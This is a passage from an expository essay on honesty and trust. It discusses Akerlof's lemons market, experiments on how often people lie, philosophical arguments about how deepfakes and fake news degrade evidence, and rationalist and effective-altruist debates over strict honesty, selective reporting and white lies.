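However, people tell one another much of what they know for free. A neighbour who knows that a syrup is fake loses almost nothing by saying so, and may keep saying it even if few people listen. Listeners can also partly believe the neighbour and ask somebody else, whereas a car buyer must either buy or walk away. The model therefore fits best where discovering the truth costs much more than producing a convincing falsehood, as with drug trials or investigative journalism.

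The model also assumes that any seller will misdescribe a car if it pays. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, added sellers who refuse to lie. If the worst cars are worth nothing, they found that every car can sell only if

α ≤ 1 / (1 + √r)

where α is an owner's valuation divided by a buyer's, and r is the share of dishonest sellers. In Akerlof's example α is 2/3, so no more than a quarter of sellers can be dishonest.

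To see why, take 120 cars, a quarter of them with dishonest owners. Eighty of the cars have a quality below 4/3. The 60 honest owners of these cars admit how poor they are and get a fair price. The other 20 owners claim that their cars are good, and buyers cannot tell them from the 40 better cars. These 60 cars have an average quality of 4/3, so buyers will pay 2 for any of them, which is just enough to persuade the owner of the best car to sell. With any more liars, the price would fall below 2 and owners would begin to withdraw the best cars. In this example, trade would then collapse completely, even though nearly three-quarters of sellers are honest.

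Even a large honest majority is not enough unless buyers can recognise cars that an honest owner has already sold as bad. Otherwise a dealer can buy such a car cheaply and resell it as a good one. People do something similar with information when they repeat as fact a claim that its author called a guess. The author's honesty helps later listeners only if they can trace the claim back to its author.

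### Where the comparison with a commons fails

Trusting one another does not use up trust the way grazing uses up a pasture. A parent who relies on a medicine label and finds that the medicine works has more reason to trust the next label. Honest dealing can therefore build trust, and a group has no reason to ration it as herders might ration grass. Bok's comparison of trust with air is better, since smoke, unlike breathing, does lasting harm to the atmosphere.

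A group can also benefit from losing some trust. When people discover that a seller's syrup is sugar water and stop buying it, their trust in him falls and they are better off. In the same passage from *Common Values* that The Dish reprinted, Bok wrote that "a measure of distrust is indispensable", and that pure trust would be no better for people than an atmosphere of pure oxygen. The shared resource worth protecting is therefore people's ability to rely on sources that deserve trust. Measuring only how much people trust one another would count misplaced trust as a benefit.

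A lie may do much of its harm to the liar, whereas an extra cow on a shared pasture mostly harms the herder's neighbours. Suppose a pharmacist could make £5 by selling a fake medicine, with a one in ten chance that her customers find out and take away £100 of future business. Her expected loss is £10, so even a selfish pharmacist would not sell it. A travelling salesman who tells the same lie but never returns to the same town can ignore that loss. The harm may then fall almost entirely on others, especially if his victims become suspicious of every salesman.

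Several of the institutions Akerlof describes make sellers more like the pharmacist. A guarantee makes the seller pay if the product is bad. A brand name lets disappointed customers punish the right company by not buying from it again. Restaurant chains give travellers a name they recognise in an unfamiliar town. Licensing works differently, because someone checks the competence of doctors and lawyers before they see any customers. News and research have rough equivalents. A newspaper's title works as a brand, and a publisher's liability for libel damages works much like a guarantee.

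Where people lack such institutions, they may have to rely on personal acquaintance, which can be expensive. Akerlof reports that large banks in Indian cities lent at 6 to 10 per cent, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or 50 per cent. The moneylenders knew their borrowers personally, whereas an outsider who tried to undercut them would tend to attract the people least likely to repay.

Akerlof warned that these institutions can concentrate power, and that a firm with a rare reputation for honesty can charge extra for it. In discussing schools, he also pointed out that a body that certifies quality must itself be credible. Patients can rely on a licensing board instead of judging thousands of doctors themselves, but if the board is corrupt, it could mislead them about all of those doctors at once.

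### How much people lie when it pays

Most people do not lie whenever it benefits them, unlike Williams's foragers and Akerlof's car sellers. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined data from 90 experimental studies, which had 44,390 participants in 47 countries. The studies used the private die rolls described earlier, or similar draws such as coin flips. The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but they could compare a group's reports with what chance would produce.

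The average report was 0.234 on a scale where 0 is the average for honest reporting and 1 means that everyone claims the highest payment, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to as much as $50 made almost no difference, and people who reported repeatedly did not learn to lie more.

Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. When they raised the chance of a winning draw from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people with losing draws who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have won is less suspicious when most people really win. Participants also lied less when the researchers could see the true result.

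Many people seem to value sincerity in roughly the way Bernard Williams thought a society needed. That makes trust less fragile than the free-rider argument suggests, because they will give up some gain to be honest even when nobody can catch them. But they are honest partly because they want to appear honest, so they may lie more when a lie would look like an ordinary truth.

If people lie because they think everyone else does, a few exposed frauds could start a rapid decline in honesty. Abeler and colleagues tested this by asking people to imagine different possible outcomes of a similar experiment. This shifted their estimates of how often others claimed the higher payment by more than 20 percentage points, but it did not make them any more likely to claim it themselves. The result is only modest evidence against a rapid decline, because a brief laboratory exercise is very different from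 years of living among people who lie, and because in most of the 90 studies the money came from the researchers, so lying did not cost another participant anything.

A trade can have a much larger share of liars than the society around it, so these results are a poor guide to whether a market will stay under the limit of one dishonest seller in four. In a coin-flip experiment where only heads pays, a score of 0.234 would mean that about 23 per cent of the people who flipped tails claimed heads. If the same share of used-car sellers were dishonest, the market would just barely work. But sellers are not a random sample of the population. Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could choose whether to take part after learning the rules, whereas people can choose to go into a trade because lying pays well in it. Honest people may also leave such a trade when they cannot compete.

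## The view that lies do harm even when nobody believes them

In Akerlof's market, nobody buys a bad car, but dishonest sellers still do harm because buyers turn down good cars too. Several philosophers similarly argue that a fake video, an invented news story or a sham scientific journal can leave people knowing less even if it fools nobody, because it weakens the real videos, stories and journals they rely on as sources of knowledge.

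### How fakes make real recordings worth less

A deepfake is a realistic video, made with machine learning, that usually shows someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argued that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. People generally trust video partly because faking it used to be slow and expensive, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explained. Footage of a minister taking a bribe was strong evidence that she had taken one, because the footage was very unlikely to exist otherwise. Once anyone can fake such footage cheaply, it might appear whether or not she took a bribe, so it is weaker evidence that she did.

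Fallis compared deepfakes to harmless king snakes whose coloured bands resemble those of the venomous coral snake. The bands reliably indicate venom where only coral snakes live, but much less reliably where king snakes live too, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the loss. Suppose 10 per cent of rumours about ministers taking bribes are true. When a rumour is true, real footage appears in 80 per cent of cases. When it is false, a fake appears in a share f of cases. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a minister took the bribe, once footage has appeared:

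P(bribe | footage) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × f)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 rumours, of which 100 are true.

| Share of false rumours with a fake (f) | Real videos | Fake videos | Chance of a bribe, given footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 40% | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 10% |

In the last row, footage is equally likely to appear whether or not the minister took a bribe. A viewer who thought the rumour was 10 per cent likely to be true before seeing the video should still think so afterwards, even though the 80 real videos are as accurate as before.

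Fallis used a measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which depends on how much a signal changes the probabilities. One version divides the new probability by the old one and takes the base-2 logarithm of the result. By that measure, footage of a bribe carries about 3.2 bits about the bribe in the first row, 2.2 in the second, 0.9 in the third and none in the last.

None of this requires anyone to believe a fake. Suppose viewers accept a rumour only when it is more likely to be true than false. With fakes at 1 per cent, they believe all the footage, so they are right about 80 bribes and wrong about 9. With fakes at 10 per cent, correct reasoning leads them to general distrust. They believe none of the footage, so no fake fools them, but they also miss 80 real bribes.

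Fakes also make the absence of footage less informative. With fakes at 1 per cent, a rumour without footage is only about 2 per cent likely to be true, which helps an innocent minister. With fakes at 80 per cent, the probability stays at 10 per cent, and it no longer helps her to point out that nobody has produced a video.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, replied that deepfakes may well produce more false positives but still pose a negligible threat. They treated photographs and videos as continuous with the signals that animals use, many of which remain useful despite some mimicry. For example, avoiding every banded snake protects a bird from a fatal bite, even if the bird also passes up a few harmless mimics it could have eaten.

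Fakes do the most damage to evidence of unexpected events, which include many scandals. If a rumour were 50 per cent likely to begin with, footage would still make it 89 per cent likely with fakes at 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the rumour in the table. The damage also depends on what people need the footage for. Footage that makes an event 47 per cent likely is enough to justify leaving a valley in case a dam has burst, but not imprisoning a minister for bribery.

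People can also look for other evidence. Psyche's *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* contrasts viewers of deepfakes, who have independent ways of checking what they see, with an imaginary man locked in a room full of televisions, who cannot check whether what they show is real. In the example with fakes at 10 per cent, a second piece of evidence as strong as the footage would raise the chance of a bribe from 47 to 88 per cent. But the second piece has to be independent of the first, and a forger who can make one video of the minister can probably make another from a different angle.

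The number of fakes in circulation is a poor measure of the damage. A thousand fake films of actresses hardly affect the value of a video of a minister as evidence, because only fakes that would show the event in question matter. Harris (2022) argued that fakes may not need to exist to threaten knowledge, because their probable existence is enough. If the minister's enemies would have faked a video of her taking a bribe had they not caught her taking one, real footage of the bribe is weak evidence even if nobody has made a fake.

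In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents claimed the video was a deepfake and Bongo was dead. According to Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

### Losing knowledge to a story one does not believe

Fallis's argument applies when fakes are common or likely enough to change the odds. In *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment*, Blake-Turner (2020) argued that a single false story can make someone lose knowledge even if they think the story is probably untrue.

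He relied on the relevant alternatives theory, which holds that a person knows something if and only if she can rule out every relevant alternative to it. A detective knows that the butler did it if the only relevant suspects are the butler, the valet and the gardener, and her evidence clears the other two. She does not have to rule out every conceivable culprit. But if someone mentions that the butler has a twin, the twin becomes relevant too. A witness who saw the butler's face cannot tell the twins apart, so the detective no longer knows who did it, although she has lost none of her evidence.

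In 2016 Colin Kaepernick, an American football quarterback, knelt during the national anthem to protest against police violence. Most of his supporters and critics agreed that he was the first quarterback to make a political protest in this way, and Blake-Turner thought their agreement put people in a position to know it. In 2018 a picture of another quarterback, Tim Tebow, kneeling on a field spread on social media. The caption falsely claimed that Tebow had knelt during the anthem in 2012 to protest against abortion, and that fans had praised him for it.

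A reader may find the Tebow story unconvincing and still be unable to rule it out. Blake-Turner noted that he had no good reason to believe that the number of stars is even, but could not rule that out either. If the reader cannot rule out Tebow's protest, then on this theory she no longer knows that Kaepernick was first. Checking the story may not fully restore what she knew, because the story may have made her wonder whether some other player knelt before Kaepernick, and that vaguer possibility is harder to rule out. Blake-Turner called salience "contagious" because considering one possibility can lead people to consider others.

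This seems to make knowledge too easy to lose. Blake-Turner considered a woman at a bus station who knows little about birth certificates. She overhears a stranger say that Barack Obama was born in Argentina and that Hawaiian birth certificates are easy to fake. It would be absurd if the remark meant that she no longer knew where Obama was born.

Blake-Turner answered that most people could rule out the stranger's claim because they know that reporters investigated Obama's birthplace thoroughly and that presidential candidates face close scrutiny. He thought that someone who knew none of this, and could not even remember that Obama had been president, would lose her knowledge that he was born in the United States. She could not keep it by reasoning that Obama was born there and so the stranger must be wrong. If that were allowed, nobody could ever lose knowledge once they had it. He said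 that people who still felt knowledge should be more durable might just have different intuitions from his.

His answer works well for Obama's birthplace, which reporters investigated at length, but most facts haven't been checked so thoroughly. Much of what people know about their neighbours or local history rests on a few reports, and a story made up by a stranger could threaten any of that knowledge. Blake-Turner also admitted that philosophers have said little about how an alternative stops being relevant. Someone who reads Descartes may worry for an afternoon that a demon is deceiving her, but by evening she again knows that she has hands. If the Tebow story stops being relevant as quickly, it does harm only for a short time.

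On Fallis's approach, too, the harm here would be much smaller. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure that Kaepernick was first, and an unsupported post lowers this to 94. If asked, she would still give the correct answer. A group of such readers could tell true from false almost as well as before. So even if Blake-Turner is right about the word "knowledge", a single story of this kind may make little practical difference.

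Blake-Turner argued separately that many such stories together could make more difference. As the stories multiply, people have more alternatives to rule out. They may also lose confidence in testimony and other institutions, and get into the habit of imagining alternatives that nobody has suggested. He stressed that these reactions can be reasonable and still leave people worse placed to learn. Someone with overwhelming evidence that a demon is deceiving her, for example, should suspend judgement about almost everything, but she will then know very little. He conceded, however, that he knew of only anecdotal evidence that repeated exposure to fake news lowers people's confidence.

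If false stories do harm without persuading anyone, people who pass them on in good faith do harm too. Blake-Turner concluded that others should reproach these people even if they are blameless. He thought that where nearly everyone shares stories carelessly, excusing people for not knowing better would sound like permission to carry on.

### How recordings keep speakers honest

Regina Rini thought that the worst effect of deepfakes would be on what people say when there is no video. She argued that recordings act as a backstop for testimony, sometimes by correcting it directly. In 1974 President Richard Nixon's aides were telling the public that he was innocent of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed otherwise. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official, denied harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone.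 He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he resigned.

Rini thought that recordings do even more good by deterring lies. Suppose a councillor would gain 10 by lying about what she said at a public meeting, but would lose 50 if a recording exposed her. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone recorded the meeting, her expected loss is 15, so she tells the truth. Now suppose that people have heard of deepfakes and would accept a genuine recording only half the time. Her expected loss falls to 7.5, which is less than she would gain, so she lies. Her word and that of everyone else in her position have become less reliable, even though nobody has made a fake of her and, in most such cases, nobody will have recorded the meeting. Other writers have called the benefit that guilty people get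 from such doubts the liar's dividend.

Rini expected the change to come through what she called backstop crises. A recording of a politician appears, the politician calls it a fake, and experts argue for weeks about a blink or a lip movement. Whichever side is right, the public learns that people can reasonably dispute a recording. Rini feared that after enough of these disputes people would reflexively distrust all recordings.

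She explained the danger by comparing photographs with paintings. In a Berlin museum she saw an 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited. The view seemed wrong to her, but she could not say why until she looked up a photograph and found that the painter had rearranged the scene. She trusted the photograph over the painting because a painting, much like testimony, is only as reliable as the person it comes from. If people came to regard recordings in the same way, they could not use them to settle disputes between witnesses, because a recording would count only as more testimony.

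Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replied that recordings have always depended on people. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on whoever designed, made and maintained it, even if she never thinks about them. Similarly, people who trust news photographs rely on a profession that punishes photographers for altering them. On this view, deceptive deepfakes break the rules for making and showing recordings, as people already did by cutting footage misleadingly or showing it out of context. Deepfakes make video less reliable without changing the kind of evidence it is. Habgood-Coote noted that Fallis had described only a change in degree, so this criticism applies mainly to Rini.

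He also argued that fake recordings are not new. William Mumler used multiple exposures to produce photographs of ghosts, and in 1869, after his trial, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as members of the Paris Commune, the city's defeated revolutionary government, and pasted the real members' heads onto them to show atrocities. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Trust in photographs survived because newspapers changed their rules. Journalists had once invented details to add colour to their stories, but by the late 1890s they were using "fake" as an insult, and newspaper photographers later adopted the same standard.

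Rini had already considered an earlier version of this objection and gave several reasons to think that video is different. People find moving pictures more gripping than still ones, so losing faith in them may be more of a shock. Forgers can produce false videos in bulk, as they already do with false news stories. People had also been able to use video to check photographs. When a picture of Joe Biden apparently biting his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for a video to find out what had happened. If people stop trusting video too, they may have nothing left to check such pictures against.

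Her most persuasive reason concerned how quickly a fake can be made. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that none of the more than 100 journalists and cameras present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him grabbing her. The videos were convincing because nobody thought anyone could have faked two matching ones so quickly. Appert could not have made a montage overnight to answer a challenge, because his montages took careful work in a studio.

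Habgood-Coote thought that convincing deepfakes were still hard to make, and pointed to a clumsy 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. That part of his argument is out of date, because ordinary users can now generate much better video. His history still shows that a profession can make its recordings trustworthy even when faking them is easy. But that took newspapers decades, and it worked because photographers, unlike people who post videos anonymously, had jobs and reputations to lose.

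In the bribery example, suppose a newspaper keeps its rate of fakes at 1 per cent by dismissing anyone who fakes a picture, while the rate among anonymous accounts reaches 40 per cent. A bribe is still 90 per cent likely if the footage comes from the newspaper, but only 18 per cent likely if it comes from an anonymous account. Viewers who can tell which source the footage came from have lost little. They lose much more if forgers can pass off their videos as the newspaper's.

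### Copying the signs of expertise

Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, applied this worry to expertise. He wanted to explain why people reject what experts have established about climate change, vaccines or evolution even though the evidence is easy to find. He argued that these people usually reason as well as everyone else but trust the wrong sources, whereas many psychologists blame biases and mental shortcuts. He compared people who reject expert findings to a tourist who reads the tourist office's map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

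People who cannot judge the science themselves have to look for signs that someone else can. Philosophers have suggested several, including qualifications, a record of successful predictions, skill in answering critics, openness about conflicts of interest and agreement with other experts. Levy thought most people already know these signs. He worried that dishonest people know them too and copy them, which he called epistemic pollution.

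Many of his examples come from *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway of how industries tried to discredit inconvenient science. Opponents of climate science set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports had the same format and sections as those of the real intergovernmental panel. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. A small group of conservative doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians. When it condemned gender reassignment surgery, many people thought it spoke for the profession, but the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics took a far more positive view.

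Suppose that 90 of the 100 organisations with names like these really speak for their professions. A parent who trusts an organisation because of its name will be right nine times in ten. If campaigners then set up another 80 that have similar names but speak for no profession, she will be right only half the time. A parent who knows about the new organisations but can't tell which they are is not much better off, because she has to doubt the 90 genuine ones as well.

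Levy therefore thought that pollution also harms people it does not fool. When the truth about the Elsevier publications came out, he wrote, both Elsevier and academic journals in general looked less legitimate. Even academics sometimes cannot tell whether a journal is genuine, so he did not think ordinary people were to blame if they trusted all journals less. He supported this with examples, not measurements of trust. Genuine institutions can pollute too. One Malaysian university urged its staff to cite one another's work, which made them look more influential than they were.

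Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agreed with Levy that cleaning up sources would do more good than training people to think critically. But they objected to his claim that people are rational to defer to authorities without much questioning. They imagined a member of a doomsday cult with a clever, charismatic leader and followers who include teachers and lawyers. When the world fails to end on the day the leader predicted, he says it will end a year later. The member asks an outsider who seems equally credible, and the outsider tells her she has joined a cult.

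Both men look like authorities, so she cannot decide which one to believe just by deferring to authorities. Simpson and Handfield thought she should obviously stop trusting the leader, because even if she cannot follow his astronomy, she can see that he is making excuses. They argued that people often make such judgements successfully, and that a theory on which she is rational to keep believing him makes it too easy to be rational.

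Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, denied ever defending uncritical deference but admitted that his book was confusing. He held that people automatically consider whether a speaker is competent, has a motive to mislead and is saying something plausible. In his view, they learn to do this as they grow up, so lessons in critical thinking can add little.

Levy also rejected the rule that a listener should heavily discount an expert whenever she thinks she has caught him making excuses. Climate sceptics follow the same rule when they accuse scientists of switching from "global warming" to "climate change" to explain away cold winters. In Levy's view, a novice who thinks she has caught an expert out is usually mistaken, and should never reach that conclusion without help from other experts. This is sensible advice about climate science, but it helps the woman in the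 cult less, because she has already asked for a second opinion and does not know which of the two men is the expert.

After Levy's clarification, the two sides disagree mostly about how much people can improve their judgement of sources. Simpson and Handfield also objected that the clean-up requires somebody to decide which journals are shams and which organisations misrepresent their professions, and that this person can't simply defer to whoever looks authoritative. They thought a group needs some people who question authorities and others who mostly rely on them.

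Levy accepted that a group needs this mixture, but wanted people to dissent only in the narrow field where they are expert. On those terms, a chemist can expose a sham chemistry journal. Other cases need no specialist. A parent with no medical knowledge could have compared the size of the two American organisations' memberships to find out which spoke for most paediatricians, but she would first have had to suspect that the name alone might mislead her.

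## The case for strict honesty in communities that seek the truth

Newspapers made photographs trustworthy by punishing staff who faked them, and scientists similarly punish colleagues who invent data. Some people think a community formed to find the truth should expect similar honesty in nearly everything its members tell one another. Two overlapping communities have argued about this for years: rationalists, who gather around the website LessWrong and try to reason more accurately, and effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

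Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, tries never to say anything literally false. In *Meta-Honesty*, he called this a kind of respect for the truth, but said he had never urged the code on anyone else. He accepted that a decent person would lie to Nazis at the door, and proposed that people at least be honest about when they would lie. Bok's presumption against lying is looser than Yudkowsky's code, since any good enough reason can override it.

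### Relying on one another's reports

Members of these communities often compare knowledge to a map that they draw together. A friend who falsely says he likes your haircut misleads you about one haircut, but a member of a research group who falsely says she has checked a figure may mislead everyone who uses it and anyone who builds on their work.

A group may reach a conclusion that fails if any one of ten members' reports is false. If each report is 99 per cent likely to be true, the conclusion has about a 90 per cent chance of being right. If each is 95 per cent likely to be true, which is good enough for most conversations, the chance falls to about 60 per cent.

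Honest mistakes do the same damage as lies. If 5 per cent of members' reports are already mistaken, lies that make another 1 per cent false lower the chance that ten independent reports are all true only from 60 to 54 per cent. Such a group might gain more from checking reports than from stricter honesty. But honesty also makes checking easier, because an honest member can explain where a figure came from, while someone who invented it has to hide that.

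### Hoffman's humility argument

Some methods of persuasion work equally well whether or not the persuader is right. In *The humility argument for honesty*, Ben Hoffman argued that anyone who uses them is assuming that he knows better than the people he persuades. This differs from the usual defense of honesty, which is that it is a way to keep a good reputation.

Hoffman's neck hurt after he took up chin-ups, and the only matching condition he found online was neck cancer. He could have described his symptoms to fit a diagnostic checklist, to make sure the doctor treated him for cancer. But his muscles were only sore from exercise. If he had persuaded the doctor, he would have lost the benefit of the doctor's knowledge, which was his reason for going.

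He made the same point about advising a friend on a relationship. The friend knows things the adviser does not, and can use that knowledge if the adviser sets out the considerations on both sides. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are good. A friend who hears the honest reasons follows 60 of the good ones and only 10 of the 30 bad ones. If the adviser instead pressures her into following all 100, she follows 10 more good recommendations but 20 more bad ones.

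A more accurate adviser could do some good by applying pressure. If the friend would still accept six in seven good recommendations and one in three bad ones without pressure, and a mistake did as much harm as a success did good, pressure would help on balance once the adviser was right more than about 82 per cent of the time. Hoffman's argument is therefore weaker when an expert advises a novice. But few people know how often they are right, and those confident enough to apply pressure may well overrate themselves.

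Hoffman also criticised matching-donation fundraisers, in which a large donor promises to add a pound for every pound that others give. If the large donor would have given the money anyway, the others' gifts bring in nothing extra. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, decided against matching for this reason. It knew that matching would raise more money and that some large donors would almost certainly agree to it, but matching would have felt dishonest.

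A genuine match can mislead people too. Suppose two donors each have £100, and charity A does 3 units of good per pound while charity B does 2. One donor considers offering to match a gift to B, and the other considers making that gift. Each counts the other's £100 as a result of her own decision, so she expects to do 400 units of good by giving to B, compared with 300 by giving to A. Both choose B, which receives £200 in total. Their money does 400 units of good, when it could have done 600 at A.

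In *Participating in Donation Matching*, Jeff Kaufman was less worried. He thought most people who join a match enjoy giving together and do not care whether the money would have been given anyway, so he saw little wrong in individuals taking part, as long as they answered honestly if asked. If he is right, matching misleads fewer people than Hoffman feared, though it can still harm people who choose one charity over another because of a match.

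### Constantin's accusation

The blogger Sarah Constantin (2017), in *EA Has A Lying Problem*, accused some effective altruists of putting the movement's growth ahead of honesty. One of her examples was a pledge to give 10 per cent of one's income to charity for life. Robert Wiblin, then at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had written that a looser reading was better, partly because more people would take the pledge. Constantin replied that a promise should be taken literally.

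She also objected to claims about leaflets that encourage people to eat less meat. By her account, Animal Charity Evaluators and its supporters treated studies of the leaflets as weak evidence that they worked, when the studies suggested that they did not. In one study, one student out of 486 became vegetarian. In another, students who received a leaflet ate no less meat and other animal products than those who did not.

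Constantin argued that anyone could use the excuse of a good cause, including a group that only claimed to do good. She compared the result to a financial bubble, where buyers look at a share's current price and ignore what the company is worth. If supporters exaggerate the good a charity does, and others decide where to give based on the supporters' enthusiasm, large sums can go to a charity that achieves nothing.

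Constantin soon withdrew part of the accusation. In *Response to Criticism* (2017), she admitted that she had exaggerated for effect and that none of the remarks she had quoted was a lie. She had meant that they defended dishonest behaviour or, in one case, seemed hostile to open debate. She had picked them because they were unusually bad, so they can't show how common such attitudes were.

Holly Elmore, another effective altruist, raised a more fundamental objection. She asked how many lives respect is worth if winning over easily persuaded people would save more lives than persuading fewer people respectfully. Constantin answered that giving to charity is optional but respecting people's consent is not. For readers who cared only about consequences, she added that people who exaggerate the merits of their favourite cause make it harder for anyone to notice that they have picked the wrong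 one. This second reply is good when the best cause is uncertain, but weaker when the evidence for a charity is already strong.

Ben Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, thought critics should meet a higher standard than those offering praise, because memorable but false criticism had destroyed organisations. He also wanted critics to talk to an organisation before publishing. Constantin accepted that Todd was not against criticism, but thought writers on friendly terms with an organisation would go easy on it.

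In *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, Raemon (2017) broadly agreed with Constantin but found her post uncooperative. In the comments, one reader said they had several criticisms of effective altruism but were unlikely to publish them, because careful versions would take too long to write and blunt ones would hurt them too much socially. Another replied that at least a dozen people were in the same position. If so, the movement's public reputation could be better than its members' private opinions of it, even if everyone who wrote about it was sincere.

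### Misleading people with true statements

A rule against lying does not prevent this kind of distortion. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a coin to show how a listener should treat a selective report. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and at first both are equally likely. After ten tosses, an advocate who wants people to think the coin favours heads truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth were heads.

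A head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails. Each head therefore doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. A listener who thinks the advocate chose those three tosses without regard to how they landed should put the odds at 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89 per cent.

A listener who knows that the advocate reports every head and no tails can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. Her odds are 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of 6 per cent. The table shows how the two listeners judge reports of different numbers of heads.

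| Heads reported from ten tosses | Probability if the listener assumes an impartial choice of tosses | Probability if the listener knows the advocate reports only and all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% |
| 7 | 99% | 94% |

Many listeners will not know which rule the advocate follows. Suppose a listener thinks the advocate is equally likely to report three tosses picked at random or to report all the heads and only the heads. After hearing about the three heads, she should put the probability at about 51 per cent, almost where she started. Her doubt about the advocate makes a true report nearly useless as evidence, just as the possibility of fakes can do to real footage.

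Yudkowsky warned people not to use selective reporting as an excuse to ignore every argument they dislike. Selected evidence is still evidence, and if one advocate reports only the coin flips that landed heads, a second who reports the tails would complete the record. Courts rely on this when they hear both sides.

The remedy fails if the people on one side keep quiet. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Zack Davis (2019) imagined a town dominated by a Green party, where nine facts bear on a decision. Three seem to favour the Greens, three favour their Blue rivals and three favour neither. Anyone who mentions more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones risks losing friends or a promotion.

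Davis scored the discussion by how evenly people mentioned the nine facts. If they mention all nine equally, the score is log₂ 9, or about 3.17. If Green partisans suppress all the Blue facts, it falls to log₂ 6, or about 2.58. If members stay within the limit but choose different Blue facts to mention, the score is about 3.03, so the group recovers most of what it would have lost. But if they all picked the same safe Blue fact, the other two would never come up.

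Davis concluded that people who have to select their evidence should say how they select it. For example, an advocate who admits to reporting only the heads from ten coin tosses has told the listener almost everything about the tosses.

Davis (2019) used this argument against Yudkowsky's code in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*. The example came from Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a state research institute wants to discredit a new metal. Its statement warns that a fissure "may" appear after heavy use and that the institute cannot entirely rule out an unknown reaction. Davis imagined a scientist drafting the statement, checking whether each sentence was literally true, and finding that it was.

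He feared that people under pressure to deceive would respond to such a code by getting better at misleading others without lying, while congratulating themselves on their honesty. He gave no evidence that this happens, and admitted that he had no better theory of honesty. The code still limits what a deceiver can do. If all ten tosses land tails, the coin's advocate has no heads to report, whereas a liar can invent as many as he likes.

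### Deep honesty

*Deep Honesty*, a post by three anonymous effective altruists, proposes the more demanding standard that people should explain what they actually believe and trust their listeners to decide for themselves. Someone who is only shallowly honest avoids false statements but chooses true ones to get the result she wants.

Part of the argument resembles Hoffman's. A speaker who picks whichever message seems likely to have the best effect can overestimate that effect, much as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. If ten messages would work equally well, and the speaker's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, she will overrate the one that looks best by about 1.5 on average. If she tells listeners what she really thinks, they have a chance to correct her.

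Deep honesty does not require people to say everything. The post recommends kindness, accepts that a cashier who asks how you are does not want a full answer, and suggests telling people when you are simplifying or avoiding a subject. Its authors followed this last suggestion, explaining that they left out their names because signing the post might look like a bid for readers' trust.

One critic pointed out that candour can hurt the listener. A boss who tells a subordinate that he is attracted to her may be harassing her, and someone who turns down a date because of the other person's facial scar would often do better not to say why. A standard of candour would also be hard to enforce. People can often catch a lie by checking it against the facts, but it is much harder to prove that someone left out what the listener most wanted to know.

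### The case for lying sometimes

Some rationalists reject the strict norm altogether. They argue that speaking is an action like any other, so people should judge a lie by its consequences, including any damage to the liar's credibility or to existing trust. An applicant who loves a job so much that interviewers find it odd might give a more accurate impression by pretending to be only moderately keen. The applicant could look for a tactful way to tell the truth, but not everyone can find one during an interview.

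One objection to strict honesty is that a reputation for it can make a group easier to exploit. If members believe one another because lying is against the rules, a con artist has good reason to join. On this view, a group should follow the Royal Society's motto and take nobody's word for anything. But if Hardwig is right, no group can check everything, so even one that distrusts newcomers needs some honest members.

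*White Lies*, a LessWrong post, makes a narrower case, based on people for whom honesty is dangerous. A gay teenager whose parents might throw him out can try to evade their questions, but he may have to lie if they ask him directly. Some men react badly to rejection, so the author sympathised with women who invent an excuse when they refuse a date. He asked very honest people to accept that others may sometimes lie to them about private matters. He considered tact a skill, and doubted that people who lie because they lack it are less moral than those who can avoid lying.

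Patients can be in a weak position too. A commenter on Hoffman's post described a woman who had all the symptoms of a thyroid disorder but could not easily change doctors. Her first doctor said her test results did not count as a thyroid disorder, and it took her months to reach a more senior doctor who treated her. Hoffman's advice to describe symptoms plainly works best for patients whose doctors listen.

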